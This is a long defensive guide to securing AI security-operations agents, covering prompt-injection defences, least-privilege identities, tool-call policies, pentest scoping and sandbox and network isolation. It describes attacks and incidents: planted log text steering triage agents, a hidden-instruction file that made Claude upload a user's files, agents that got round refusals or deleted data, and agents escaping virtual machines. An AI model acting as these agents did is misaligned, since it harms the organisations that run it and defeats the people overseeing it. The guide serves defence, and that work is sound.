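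On Tencent's own benchmark, the skill scanner caught 99.7% of malicious skills when it used Claude Opus 4.6 and wrongly flagged 6.6% of harmless ones. With GPT-5.5, it wrongly flagged 18.7% of harmless ones. The published rates imply that about 70% of the test cases were malicious. If only 1% of the skills in a marketplace were malicious, about 87% of the Opus version's warnings would be wrong. That error rate is acceptable if a warning only leads someone to read the skill before installing it. A clean result doesn't cover later updates, so the team should pin the version it installs and scan each new one.

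### Filters, labels and cross-checks

Filters try to detect planted text before the model reads it. In Shah's test, Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none. Amazon's did not inspect tool results. The filters detected the same attacks when Shah removed the surrounding log format, so they apparently classified text as harmless when it looked like routine operations.

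A filter designed for one kind of record may do better. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment in which planted monitoring data led IT agents to compromise their own systems. Cleaning the data according to its structure blocked those attacks without harming the agents' normal work. In a SOC, the filter should keep the original text where people can read it, because a sentence in an account name field is good evidence of an attack.

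Labels mark certain text as data, not instructions, for the model. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning thought that a label in CAI had backfired by making the text look officially approved. In Pandey and Bhujang's more favourable results, labels cut the success rate of false authority claims from 68% to 15%. Labels are very easy to add, so they seem worth using, but a model can still accept false claims in labelled text.

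An agent can also check a claim against a source the attacker doesn't control. The sign-in agent could look up the travel service's addresses in the company's own list instead of trusting the log. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes comparing logs with other measurements of the same system, but warns that several sources can agree and still be wrong.

### Separating reading from acting

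A stronger defence assumes that the planted text will sometimes fool the model and limits what it can change. One component reads the untrusted data but has no tools, while another can act but never sees the data. For the sign-in agent, the second component could be ordinary code:

```python
# ILLUSTRATION ONLY
account = alert.account_id                  # from the identity system
known = device_is_known(alert.device_id)    # from the device register
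answer = reader.run(logs, tools=[])         # sees attacker's text, cannot act

if answer == "intruder" and not known:
    end_sessions(account)
elif answer == "harmless" and known:
    close(alert)
else:
    send_to_analyst(alert)
```

The planted note could change `answer` to "harmless", but the alert would still go to an analyst because the intruder's device is unknown. The note couldn't make the agent end someone else's sessions, because the account comes from the alert.

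The separation fails if the reader passes free text to another model that can act, because that text may contain the attacker's instructions. This is roughly what happened with Sentry. Even a one-word answer can be wrong. When limited to fixed answers, GPT-4o mini still labelled 33% of attacks with false authority claims as harmless. *PocketAgents* (2026), which describes defensive agents whose proposed actions must pass through fixed code, acknowledges the same limit. A crafted log line can't send a command straight to the enforcement system, but it could lead the agent to the wrong conclusion. In the sketch, an intruder who controlled the employee's laptop could still get the alert closed, because the device would be known.

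### Fixing the plan first

A team can also set an agent's steps in advance, before the agent reads any untrusted data. The sign-in agent's plan might be to check the last 30 days of sign-ins, search for activity since the alert and then choose one of three verdicts. Log text could still influence the verdict, but it couldn't add a step, such as changing a DNS record, or end the investigation early.

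AI-Infra-Guard uses a similar defense when it scans hostile code. Its harness treats everything the scanner reads as data, so nothing in that code can add tasks or mark the scan as finished. The scanner also can't read files outside the project it is checking.

However, a fixed plan removes much of an agent's advantage over a playbook. An agent that couldn't add steps might find the forwarding rule but be unable to check whether other employees' mailboxes had the same one. A reasonable compromise is to let the model add read-only searches within the company's own systems, but fix in advance which actions it may take and on which account. Limits on its credentials and outgoing network traffic would reduce the damage if this failed.

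### Causing an action or preventing one

Attackers can exploit a rule that tells an agent to do nothing whenever it is unsure, even though the rule is meant to make the agent safe. An intruder who persuades the agent to dismiss an alert gains time to steal data.

Making the agent contain everything suspicious has the opposite problem. An attacker who wants to stop a company from paying its staff might only need to make the payroll server look infected so that the agent isolates it. He could also trick the agent into disabling the security team's accounts just before an attack. Even if the agent raises a false alarm without containing anything, analysts may investigate the payroll server while he works elsewhere.

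Repetition makes it harder to get every alert dismissed but easier to trigger a containment. If an attack sets off ten alerts and planted text has an independent 68% chance of getting each one dismissed, all ten will be dismissed only about 2% of the time. Triggering a containment takes just one success, so with an independent 1% chance per attempt, 100 failed sign-ins would give an attacker about a 63% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since text that fools a model once will often fool it again. This helps the intruder who wants every alert dismissed, especially if one agent reads all ten together.

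A team should therefore let the agent close a serious alert, or contain an account or computer, only when there is evidence that the attacker couldn't have written. Cases without such evidence can go to an analyst. An attacker might then flood the analysts with uncertain cases, but an ordinary rule that counts failed sign-ins from one address can spot the simplest version of this attack without reading any of the attacker's text.

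## What should a security agent be permitted to do?

A security agent should have only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. Security engineers call this least privilege. For the sign-in agent, this could mean letting it run a few log searches freely and end sessions only under strict conditions, while giving it no way to delete an account. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because the model might not follow an instruction.

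### Telling the model and stopping the model

Gravwell, which sells a platform for storing and searching security data, released five agents in September 2026 for work such as triaging alerts and writing nightly summaries. In *Gravwell AI Security Agents Have One Hard Limit* (Smith, 2026), David Fritz, the company's vice-president of research, said that no setting lets an agent delete anything. An agent with write access can still create and change things, and Gravwell mostly limits this by telling the model what not to do. Fritz compared this to the instructions in Claude Code and said that the model "can choose to ignore that".

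Each Gravwell agent follows a fixed graph of steps, and every step has its own list of tools. During triage, the agent can make certain queries but can't create anything or reach the public internet. It then passes its findings to the step that writes advice for the analyst. If Gravwell's code enforces the tool lists, as it presumably does, a model that ignores its instructions still can't use a tool that isn't on the current step's list. Gravwell plans to offer a freer mode later this year, in which the agent loops until it is done. Customers who switch it on will depend more on the remaining limits.

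Even with the ban on deletion, an agent that is allowed to change a saved search can overwrite it with nonsense, which is about as bad as deleting it unless somebody kept a copy.

A team can check whether a limit is enforced by asking what would happen if the model tried to break it. Replit's code freeze wouldn't have stopped a deletion, but a credential without permission to delete would have. Instructions are still worth writing because they reduce the number of attempts, as a single sentence did in Shah's test, but other controls have to stop the attempts that remain.

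### Whose permissions does the agent use?

When an agent sends a request to another system, the request carries an identity, and that system checks what the identity may do. A team can let the agent use a person's account, act on behalf of a signed-in user, or have its own identity.

| Arrangement | Whose permissions apply | What the log shows | What a mistake can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed user account | The user's | Usually only the user | Anything the user may do and the agent has a tool for |
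| Access delegated for a request | Only those that the agent and the user both have | The agent and the user | The user's data, and anything else both may change |
| Dedicated agent identity | The agent's own | The agent | Anything the team has granted to the agent |

Running an agent under an existing user's account is the easiest option to set up and often the riskiest. According to Microsoft, a Security Copilot agent that connects this way inherits the user's access while it runs, and Copilot can't retrieve data that the user's roles don't permit. This limit is enforced outside the model, but it doesn't help much if the user is an administrator, as the person who sets up a security agent often is. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) acknowledges that agents often act with users' own permissions.

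An agent that uses an engineer's account also makes the audit log harder to interpret. Entra, Microsoft's identity system, labels the identities in its audit records by type, and Microsoft gives `notAgentic` as the label for an ordinary user. If the engineer's account ended forty sessions overnight, an investigator might have no quick way to tell whether the engineer or the agent did it.

An agent that acts for a user through delegated access needs its own permissions and the user's consent, according to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber staged an example in which an agent acted for a user with the Global Administrator role, which controls the whole directory of accounts. The agent had permission only to handle mail and mailbox settings and to read groups and the user's profile, so it couldn't have created an account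 or assigned a role. It could still send an outsider an email titled "Here is your invoice" in the user's name.

The mail log identified both the agent and the user, but it listed a Microsoft address as the source. Graeber had to match the entry with two other logs to find the real address and the agent's name. Entra doesn't explicitly record that an agent was acting for somebody, so investigators have to infer it from a combination of fields. A team would benefit from practising this before an incident.

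Delegation suits an agent that answers an analyst's questions in a chat window, but not the sign-in agent, which has no signed-in analyst to act for at 02:14. Microsoft recommends that agents use their own identity for this kind of background work. It also prefers a dedicated identity for its Security Copilot agents because that makes their actions easier to audit and limits the damage if someone steals the identity.

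### Where a dedicated identity falls short

Entra blocks some dangerous permissions for agents, but a team can't count on it to reject a bad choice. Graeber writes that it blocks most of the dangerous ones, but Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) is less reassuring. The company tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agent identities, and Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Most of the 944 are probably harmless, but Compass Security classes six as dangerous. One of the six lets an agent add credentials to other applications, although Entra blocks a permission with almost the same name and effect. Compass Security used another to make an ordinary account a Global Administrator. The company also found no restriction on the roles an agent can hold in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, including Owner.

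Shared credentials are another weakness. Entra creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint, which holds the credentials for all of them. Anyone who obtains those credentials can act as any agent made from that blueprint and create new ones. An agent that only reads logs should therefore not share a blueprint with one that disables accounts. The blueprint's owner can add credentials to it, so the owner's account needs as much protection as the most powerful agent.

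Agents can also inherit permissions through the blueprint, and these don't appear on the agent's own record. A reviewer who looks only at that record could conclude that an agent has almost no access when it can read every group in the organisation.

### Which custom agents can have their own identity?

The answer depends on where the team built the agent. In Security Copilot, only agents built by Microsoft can have a dedicated identity. For custom agents and those from other companies, Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents* tells customers to assign an existing user account. A Global Administrator must first approve any access these agents have to data in Microsoft's products.

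Copilot Studio, Microsoft's general builder for business agents, has given new agents their own identities automatically since 18 March 2026, unless the customer opted out. Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities* adds that administrators can review those agents' permissions and sign-ins in Entra. Entra treats many older Copilot Studio agents as ordinary applications, and a team must rebuild an agent to change this. Microsoft advises against rebuilding heavily used agents until it offers an automatic method, so the busiest agents may keep their older identities longest. Developers who write their own agent can create a blueprint and an identity for it, then change the code to use them.

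A team can reasonably give a custom agent in Security Copilot its own user account, with the fewest permissions that will work. The log then shows the agent's account name, and the agent doesn't inherit an engineer's other rights. The team should also check the permissions of the workflows the agent starts. If the workflow that ends sessions has its own administrator credential, restricting the agent's account won't restrict the workflow.

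### Tools, credentials, targets and rates

A narrow tool does one job with a few fixed inputs, such as ending one account's sessions, while a general command line accepts any command. A misled model can do much more with the command line, even with the same credential, because a harness can check an account name but can't predict the effect of every possible command. If the harness blocks the usual command for deleting files, the model may still be able to delete them with a script.

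Search tools can also give an agent more access than they appear to. If the model writes its own log queries, it may be able to read any table its credential gives access to, perhaps including private messages. Fixed queries with blanks for the account and dates are safer, but they only cover questions someone foresaw. A team could instead let the model write its own queries but restrict them to a short list of tables. Agents that examine code or attack practice servers usually need a command line, so the team has to limit them mainly through the sandbox and the network.

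Credentials should expire soon after the job ends. In Compass Security's demonstration, the agent's access token lasted about ten minutes, but the secret that could request more tokens was valid for a year. The harness should therefore keep the long-lived secret where the agent's tools can't read it. Short-lived credentials mainly help against theft and forgotten access, and would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, which took only seconds.

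Microsoft's system for granting temporary privileges now covers AI agents, in preview (Microsoft, 2026). Temporary privileges add little protection if the agent can activate a powerful role whenever it requests one. They would help more if activation required an open alert or a person's approval.

The harness should take the target of any serious action from a trusted system. For the sign-in agent, it would use the account number in the alert, as in the earlier sketch that separated reading from acting. Rate limits reduce the damage when an agent repeats a mistake. With a cap of five lockouts an hour, the agent that locked out 99 people in the earlier example would have locked out only about 20 in four hours. If reaching the cap also paused the agent until an analyst checked it, it would have stopped at five.

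The cap on the agent's actions has to apply across all runs, because each alert starts a new run and a separate cap for each would reset every time. An attacker could use up the shared cap with false alarms before attacking the account he wants. Once the cap is reached, further alerts should therefore go to an analyst, with a warning that the agent has stopped acting.

### A policy check on every tool call

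The harness can enforce many of these limits in one place by checking each tool call before running it. Prismor, a free open-source tool, does this for coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. It compares each call with a policy, then allows the call, warns about it or blocks it (Pogorelec, 2026). A warning is useful to a developer at the keyboard, but an agent working overnight needs a rule that blocks the call or sends it to someone on duty.

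Prismor's rules start in an observe mode, which records what they find without blocking anything. This lets the user see whether a rule would stop legitimate work before deciding whether to enforce it, but observe mode offers no protection in the meantime. Prismor's developers found that checking the rules added a delay of 0.8 milliseconds per call in simulated sessions.

A security team with its own harness could write a similar check. A simplified policy for the sign-in agent might look like this:

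```yaml
# ILLUSTRATION ONLY
agent: sign-in-agent
default: refuse                  # any call not listed below

search_logs:
  logs: [sign-ins, devices, mailbox changes]
  period: last 30 days
  limit: 40 per run

message_employee:
  account: the one in the alert
  limit: 1 per alert

end_sessions:
  account: the one in the alert
  device: unknown
  never: [emergency accounts, service accounts]
  limit: 5 per hour, all runs together

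disable_account:
  account: the one in the alert
  never: [emergency accounts, service accounts]
  approval: on-call analyst
  limit: 5 per hour, all runs together
```

Emergency accounts let administrators back in when everything else fails, and service accounts belong to programs, such as the payroll system.

Suppose the agent has found the forwarding rule and asks to end the finance employee's sessions. The check finds `end_sessions` in the policy and confirms that the requested account matches the one in the alert. The device register has no record of the device, the account is on neither protected list, and the agent has ended sessions twice in the past hour. The check therefore allows the call. The harness then fetches a short-lived credential, runs the call and records the result.

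Suppose planted text in a log leads the model to conclude that the intruder is using the security manager's account. The agent tries to end the manager's sessions. The policy allows the tool, but the account isn't the one in the alert, so the check blocks the call. The harness returns a message that the call was outside the agent's permissions and that any concern should go in its report. The check can block the call without recognising the planted text as an attack. Prismor looks for such text, but its pattern rules are less reliable when an attacker rewords it. An optional check by a language model catches more.

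This refusal means the agent would have to leave the manager's account alone even if it really were compromised, until a separate alert was raised or an analyst dealt with it. A call can also satisfy every condition in the policy and still be a mistake. If the finance employee were travelling with a new laptop, for example, the agent could wrongly end her sessions.

A model shouldn't respond to a refusal by looking for a way around it, as the agent at PocketOS and several Claude models did when they were blocked. The harness could end the run after two or three refusals and pass the case to an analyst. The agent must also be unable to edit its own policy. According to Microsoft, Security Copilot records when somebody creates, updates or deletes an agent. A team with its own harness should keep a similar record of every change to the policy.

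Entra can also apply its own, coarser rules. Microsoft provides templates for blocking agents it considers high-risk and for setting separate rules for agents that work alone and those that act for a user. These rules work even if the harness has a bug, but they only control whether the agent can access a system and can't restrict which employee's account it picks once inside. Every Entra customer can use agent identities, but these controls need additional licences.

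### The sign-in agent's permissions

The full set of permissions for the sign-in agent might look like this:

| Action | Possible harm | Can somebody undo it? | Permission | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs | The agent reads private data or a password | No | Allowed | Three kinds of log, last 30 days |
| Message the employee | An intruder reads the message and hurries | No | Allowed | Phone number on file, fixed wording, once per alert |
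| Write the report | A wrong account misleads the analyst | Yes | Allowed | May add to the case but not change the evidence |
| Close the alert | An intruder gains time | Partly: an analyst can reopen it | Allowed with conditions | Known device, and the employee confirms the sign-in |
| End sessions | The employee loses unsaved work | Mostly: she can sign in again | Allowed with conditions | As in the policy |
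| Disable the account | The employee can't work | Yes, but somebody has to restore it | Needs approval | As in the policy |
| Switch off a forwarding rule | Legitimate email stops arriving where it should | Yes, for later emails | Needs approval | Save a copy, and don't delete the rule |
| Delete an account or change its role | Lost data, or an intruder with more power | Sometimes | Forbidden | No tool, and no credential that could do it |

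Whether an agent's action is reversible depends partly on what happens before someone reverses it. Microsoft counts a change to an alert's status as easy to reverse, and the status itself is easy to restore. But if the agent closes a real alert at 02:20 and an analyst reopens it at 09:00, the intruder has had more than six hours in the mailbox.

An agent's permission to disable an account should also depend on whose account it is. Disabling a trainee's account for an hour is a nuisance, but disabling a surgeon's account mid-shift could hurt a patient. A hospital would want more names on the protected list than a small software company would.

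### Turning an authorisation into an enforced scope

A penetration test starts with a document in which the system's owner agrees to the attack. A human tester reads it and is responsible for following it. An agent may stop following one of the document's limits after a few turns, so the team has to translate the document into rules enforced by software that the agent doesn't control.

Suppose the owner of the customer portal authorises a test of the portal and a practice server from 7 to 11 December, at night only. The document excludes a payment company's server and forbids flooding a service with traffic, guessing staff passwords, and changing or deleting customer data. The machine-readable version might be:

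```yaml
# ILLUSTRATION ONLY
targets:
- 203.0.113.10, port 443          # customer portal
- 203.0.113.11, all ports         # practice server
excluded:
- 203.0.113.12                    # payment company
start_times: 7-11 December 2026, 22:00 UTC
length: 7 hours each
max_requests_per_second: 20
forbidden_tools: [traffic_flooder, password_guesser]
portal_login: test customer with invented data
```

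A firewall outside the agent's machine can enforce the addresses, ports and hours almost exactly. The excluded server is already unreachable because it isn't on the list of targets, but naming it helps anyone who later edits the list. On shared hosting, one address can serve several companies, so the team also needs a proxy that checks the name of the requested site.

The bans on particular techniques are harder to enforce. Removing a password guesser does little if the agent has a command line, since it can write another in a minute. The cap on requests slows guessing and prevents a single agent from flooding the portal. The ban on changing data is the weakest of these limits, because the firewall can't distinguish a harmless request to the portal from one that deletes a customer's record. The test login reduces the danger, but the agent is looking for a way past such restrictions. If the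 owner can't accept that risk, the agent should test a copy of the portal.

If the agent takes over the practice server, it can run commands there and launch further attacks from that server's address. A firewall around the agent's own machine can't filter that traffic, so the practice server needs its own limits on outgoing traffic. When the night's test ends, the team should also stop any programs the agent has left running on the server.

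Someone other than the file's author should compare it with the signed document, because one wrong digit could permit the agent to attack a stranger's system. The person who signed must also have the right to authorise the test. A company can authorise a test of its own website, but it can't authorise a test of a supplier's server just because the website depends on it.

### Where the official guidance is specific

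OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, describes a risk called "excessive agency" in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025). The causes it lists are too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. It recommends avoiding open-ended tools such as a command line, limiting how often the agent can act, and having the downstream system check each request instead of relying on the model to enforce its own limits. It also recommends running tools with the user's own permissions, which is good advice for a chat assistant but doesn't work for an agent started by an alert, because that agent has no user. OWASP also recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, but each team has to decide which actions those are.

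*SP 800-53*, the catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, requires least privilege for people and for processes acting on their behalf, a general rule that covers agents without naming them. In February 2026 NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper consisting mostly of questions to industry about how to identify agents, delegate authority to them and trace what they did. For penetration tests, NIST's *SP 800-115* (2008) contains a detailed template for written rules of engagement. It dates from a time when only people had to follow such rules, so a team has to work out for itself how to turn them into firewall settings.

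The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies give the most cautious advice, which is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That is a starting point, but a SOC would struggle to apply it literally. Even reading sign-in logs is sensitive, and ending one trainee's sessions is probably less risky than closing an alert about the finance director. Judging each action separately, as in the table above, seems more useful than classing the whole agent as low-risk or high-risk.

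These bodies agree about least privilege, so a team that follows one body's guidance will rarely contradict another's. The team will still have to set numerical limits, such as how many accounts an agent may disable in an hour, based on its own tests and tolerance for lockouts.

### The cost of too little access

Tight limits can make an agent useless. Prismor's developers score their presets for coverage and for friction, meaning how much a preset gets in the way. The preset for ordinary development has 31% coverage and 9% friction. The strictest one, which cuts off the network and the command line, has 100% coverage and 90% friction. These are the developers' own scores, but the pattern is believable, and people tend to switch off a tool with that much friction.

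Missing access can also cause an investigating agent to reach wrong verdicts. If a log store returns an empty list for a forbidden search, the agent may treat the result as evidence that the alert is harmless, as agents did in the replay tests. The tool should return an explicit refusal, and the harness should prevent the agent from closing an alert when it couldn't read a log it needed. Giving an agent read access to one more log is sometimes safer than leaving it to improvise.

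An agent with too little power may respond to an attack too slowly. Microsoft describes a phishing campaign that took about fourteen days a year ago, and comparable recent activity that took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. With a cap of five accounts an hour, the sign-in agent could end sessions for about ten accounts in that time. Most of the 3,000 users presumably didn't lose their accounts, but ten could still be far too few. A team could let an analyst raise the cap temporarily after somebody confirms a large attack. If the agent could raise the cap itself, an attacker could get the whole company locked out by faking a large attack.

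Microsoft's vulnerability shielding feature, which is still in preview but on by default in Defender, temporarily protects systems that lack a patch. During an attack it acts without waiting for approval, and Microsoft says it chooses the narrowest protection that will work. A security team could use the same approach for the finance employee. Ending her sessions wouldn't keep the intruder out for long, and an analyst might take half an hour to approve disabling her account. Blocking sign-ins from the one foreign address in the meantime would slow the intruder down, and it would inconvenience very few people if the agent were wrong.

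## What can a sandbox contain, and what can it not?

A sandbox can limit which files an agent's code touches and which systems it contacts, even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. It can't protect a production system that the agent is authorised to change, because the permissions that allow useful changes also allow harmful ones. A sandbox therefore works much better for an agent that looks for flaws in a copy of a program than for one that disables employees' accounts.

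*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) distinguishes two boundaries. The boundary between the sandbox and the computer it runs on, called the host, stops the agent from deleting the owner's files or installing malware there. The boundary between the sandbox and the network keeps data in and protects other organisations from the agent. A team needs both, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got online through a service their sandboxes were allowed to use.

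### Four kinds of isolation

A program opens files, starts other programs and sends data through requests to the kernel, called system calls. The kinds of isolation differ mainly in which software handles these calls.

The lightest kind of sandbox restricts an ordinary process. Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS let a team list the files a program may use, and seccomp, also on Linux, blocks system calls the program doesn't need. The host's kernel enforces these rules, so a flaw in that kernel could let the agent's code escape the sandbox and take over the computer. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the loss of speed as very low. A bigger problem is that some programs fail under the restrictions, and people then exempt them. In the macOS setup that Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes, exempted commands run outside the sandbox with no network filter.

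A container gives a program its own view of files, the network and other running programs. The program still sends its system calls to the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could expose the host and every other container. Containers slow programs only slightly and run most Linux software unchanged, but how well they isolate a program depends on their settings. Anthropic's example settings remove administrative powers, make the system files read-only, cap memory and the number of processes, and cut off the network.

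gVisor adds a separate layer for system calls. Docker explains how it works. A component called the Sentry intercepts each system call and handles it with its own version of Linux's file, memory and network functions. If the Sentry needs the host's kernel, for example to read a disk, it makes a much more restricted request. An attacker would first have to exploit a flaw in the Sentry, and would then still have only limited access to the real kernel.

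gVisor can be slow. Anthropic reports that pure calculation runs at almost full speed, simple system calls run at about half speed, and work that constantly opens and closes files runs 10 to 200 times slower. Scanning a large code repository means opening and closing many files, so a team should time a real job before committing to gVisor. gVisor also runs only on Linux, and some programs won't work in it because the Sentry doesn't support every system call.

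A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and very few simulated devices. If the agent's code exploits a flaw in that kernel, it gains control of the virtual machine but not of the host. To reach the host, the code also has to exploit the software that runs the virtual machine or the part of the host's kernel that supports it. AWS's Firecracker can start a microVM in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, although Anthropic rates the overhead of virtual machines as high. Most Linux software works in a microVM because the microVM runs a real Linux kernel.

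Virtual machines also hide the agent from the defenders' own tools. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that companies evaluating its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, asked why their endpoint protection couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which a security team will want more than most customers do, but it accepts that this isn't live monitoring.

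### How do they compare in practice?

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) tested five products on one Linux server. It counted the kinds of system call that reached the host during a data-processing job, ran 28 checks for host details that code inside the sandbox could read, and collected two years of published flaws that might let code escape.

| Product | Kind | Kinds of system call reaching the host | Host details exposed (of 28) | Possible escape flaws published by May 2026 |
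|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container | 62 | 10 | 4 |
| gVisor | Separate system-call layer | 41 | 2 | 0 |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The container did worst in every column, partly because Daytona starts containers in a privileged mode that switches off several protections. In the last column, gVisor's zero is more reassuring than libkrun's. Google continuously tests gVisor with automated tools that search for flaws, and researchers have studied it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public testing of that kind for libkrun and no academic study, so its zero may only mean that nobody has looked for flaws.

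The last column also leaves out the Linux kernel, which had about 3,500 published flaws in the same period. Containers are the most exposed to these because they use the host's kernel directly. Late updates are another danger. Arrakis had kept the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for more than 471 days and missed fixes for two serious flaws. A team might gain more from installing updates quickly than from deliberating between two kinds of microVM.

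Events since May have made virtual machines look less secure. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports a kernel flaw that let a virtual machine read the host's memory in live sandboxes run by the cloud company Vercel, though researchers had run code on the host only in lab tests. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that others extended the attack to Firecracker in November.

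Agents can also find such flaws themselves. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 Cyber escaped from an ordinary virtual machine three times when told to try. *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (InfoQ, 2026) concludes that teams should choose virtual machines with as little exposed code as possible and patch quickly.

Strong isolation matters most for agents that write exploits, because they have the skill and the tools to attack their own sandbox. A team running such an agent should probably put the microVM on a separate computer that holds nothing valuable and has no route to the office network. Merikan (2026), in *You better put your Agent in a Sandbox*, considers a separate machine the most secure option but warns that it is expensive and hard to maintain. A separate machine would be excessive for a triage agent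 that can only call six fixed functions and never runs code of its own.

### Choosing between four tools

Few teams will build all this from scratch. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), published by Kudelski Security in November, compares four tools that provide much of it: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and NVIDIA's OpenShell. The table uses Prasakis's classification for the first three and NVIDIA's own description of OpenShell.

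| Tool | Isolation | Kernel the agent's code uses | Open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| nono | Landlock or Seatbelt | The host's | Yes |
| Docker Sandboxes | MicroVM | Its own | No |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | Its own | Yes |
| OpenShell | Landlock and seccomp | The host's | Yes |

Sekaran and Selajev explain in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* that each Docker Sandbox, unlike an ordinary container, has its own kernel and a private copy of Docker's engine, so an agent can build and run its own containers without controlling the host's. Microsandbox also gives each sandbox its own kernel, and it advertises network rules for each task and placeholders for credentials. NVIDIA says OpenShell blocks all outgoing connections unless a policy file permits them.

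For an agent that runs malware or tests exploits, the two microVM tools seem the better starting point, because an exploit of an ordinary kernel flaw is more likely to stay inside the microVM. nono or OpenShell may be enough for an agent that mostly reads code on a developer's laptop. None of these tools gives complete protection. In September, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* tested nono, Claude Code's built-in sandbox and two of TNG's own sandboxes against six kinds of attack. None stopped all six, though TNG considers any of them better than no sandbox.

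Ease of use also deserves some weight, since people avoid sandboxes that are awkward to use. In Prasakis's informal survey of 68 people who use coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel scored highest on Prasakis's 23 tests of convenience features, but SideKernel is Prasakis's own product.

A sandbox protects only against the parts of the agent that run inside it. Strands Agents describes running the whole agent in the sandbox, or keeping the harness outside and using the sandbox to run commands. The second arrangement keeps the harness's secrets and records away from the code the agent runs. Anthropic had a different reason for moving Cowork's harness outside its virtual machine. Whenever the machine failed to start, the whole product had been unusable.

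The second arrangement is risky because some tools also stay outside the sandbox. Merikan warns that coding agents' built-in sandboxes typically restrict shell commands but leave file tools and MCP servers running on the host. A team should therefore list every tool and note where it runs, because one unrestricted file tool on the host would let the agent bypass even a microVM that works perfectly.

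### Controlling the network

The safest starting rule is to block all outbound traffic and then allow only the few named destinations the task needs. An agent that examines code, for example, might need the model provider's interface and one store of approved packages. In Anthropic's example, the container has no network connection. It can reach the outside only through a local link to a proxy, a program on the host that checks each request and forwards the ones it accepts.

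The network must block direct connections so that the agent's code can't bypass the proxy. Many programs get the proxy's address from an environment variable, but some ignore it, and *Arctic-SWE* (2026) points out that a model can see the variable and remove it.

Firewall rules need to identify destinations by name as well as by numeric address, because outside services change their addresses. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents on Kubernetes (software that runs containers across many machines) that uses a firewall that can filter by name. Its sandboxes normally have no outside access, and agents can reach only the name service, a gateway to their tools and listed hosts such as the model's interface.

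Name lookups need control because they can carry data out of the sandbox. If the agent's code looks up a name that contains a stolen password, the request may reach a server run by the attacker, even if no connection follows. The simplest defence is to let only the proxy look up names, and only for permitted destinations. Code can also hide lookups inside ordinary encrypted web traffic, which Apache Magpie describes as a blind spot in its setup. Blocking unlisted web hosts prevents most of these hidden lookups.

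Encryption also limits what a proxy can check. A basic proxy sees the destination that a program claims to want, but not the request inside, and code can sometimes disguise the real destination. A stricter proxy decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again. This lets it control what the agent does at a permitted destination. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026) has rules for the host, the path (the part of the address after the host's name) and the method (whether the request fetches or sends data). A policy for the code-examining agent might look like this:

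```yaml
# ILLUSTRATION ONLY
default: deny
name_lookups: proxy only

allow:
- host: model.example
  method: POST
  path: /messages
  credential: team's key, added by the proxy
- host: packages.example
  method: GET
  path: /approved/*
```

The proxy can read all the traffic it decrypts, so the team has to protect it and its logs carefully. The team also has to install the proxy's certificate inside the sandbox, and some programs reject that certificate.

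### Every permitted service is part of the boundary

In one case, a file in a Cowork user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's Anthropic API key. Claude followed the instructions, reading other files in the folder and uploading them to the attacker's account. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the proxy allowed the upload because it went through Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to function.

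Anthropic now treats a list of permitted destinations as a list of granted capabilities, because allowing access to its own API had also allowed uploads to anybody's account. The company added a proxy that rejects any request without the virtual machine's own session token, so an attacker's key no longer works.

A security team can check what an agent could do through each service its sandbox can reach. A ticketing system may be able to email outsiders, and a service that checks suspicious files may share them with other customers. *Avalon-M1* notes that a package store can give away the answer to a test of the agent's skill, because it may contain the fixed version of a program. If the team can't restrict a service to the functions the agent needs, a small tool outside the sandbox can offer only those functions.

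The filter can also have flaws. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that researchers found a way to send data past Vercel's list of approved destinations. In Anthropic's experience, gVisor and the virtual machine software have been dependable, but the company's own proxy failed. Anthropic concludes that the weakest layer is the one a team builds itself, which is a good reason to use an established proxy and keep custom code short.

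### Keeping secrets outside

An agent can't leak a password that never enters its sandbox. The proxy can hold the real credential and attach it to approved requests in four steps:

1. The agent's code sends a request with no credential, or with a placeholder.
2. The proxy checks the destination, path and method against the policy.
3. If the policy permits the request, the proxy adds the real credential.
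4. The outside service receives a valid request, and the agent receives only the reply.

If planted text causes the agent to print all its settings, an attacker gets a useless placeholder. Docker Sandboxes similarly keep sign-in details outside the sandbox. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* explains that when a user signs in to Claude from inside one, the session token stays on the host.

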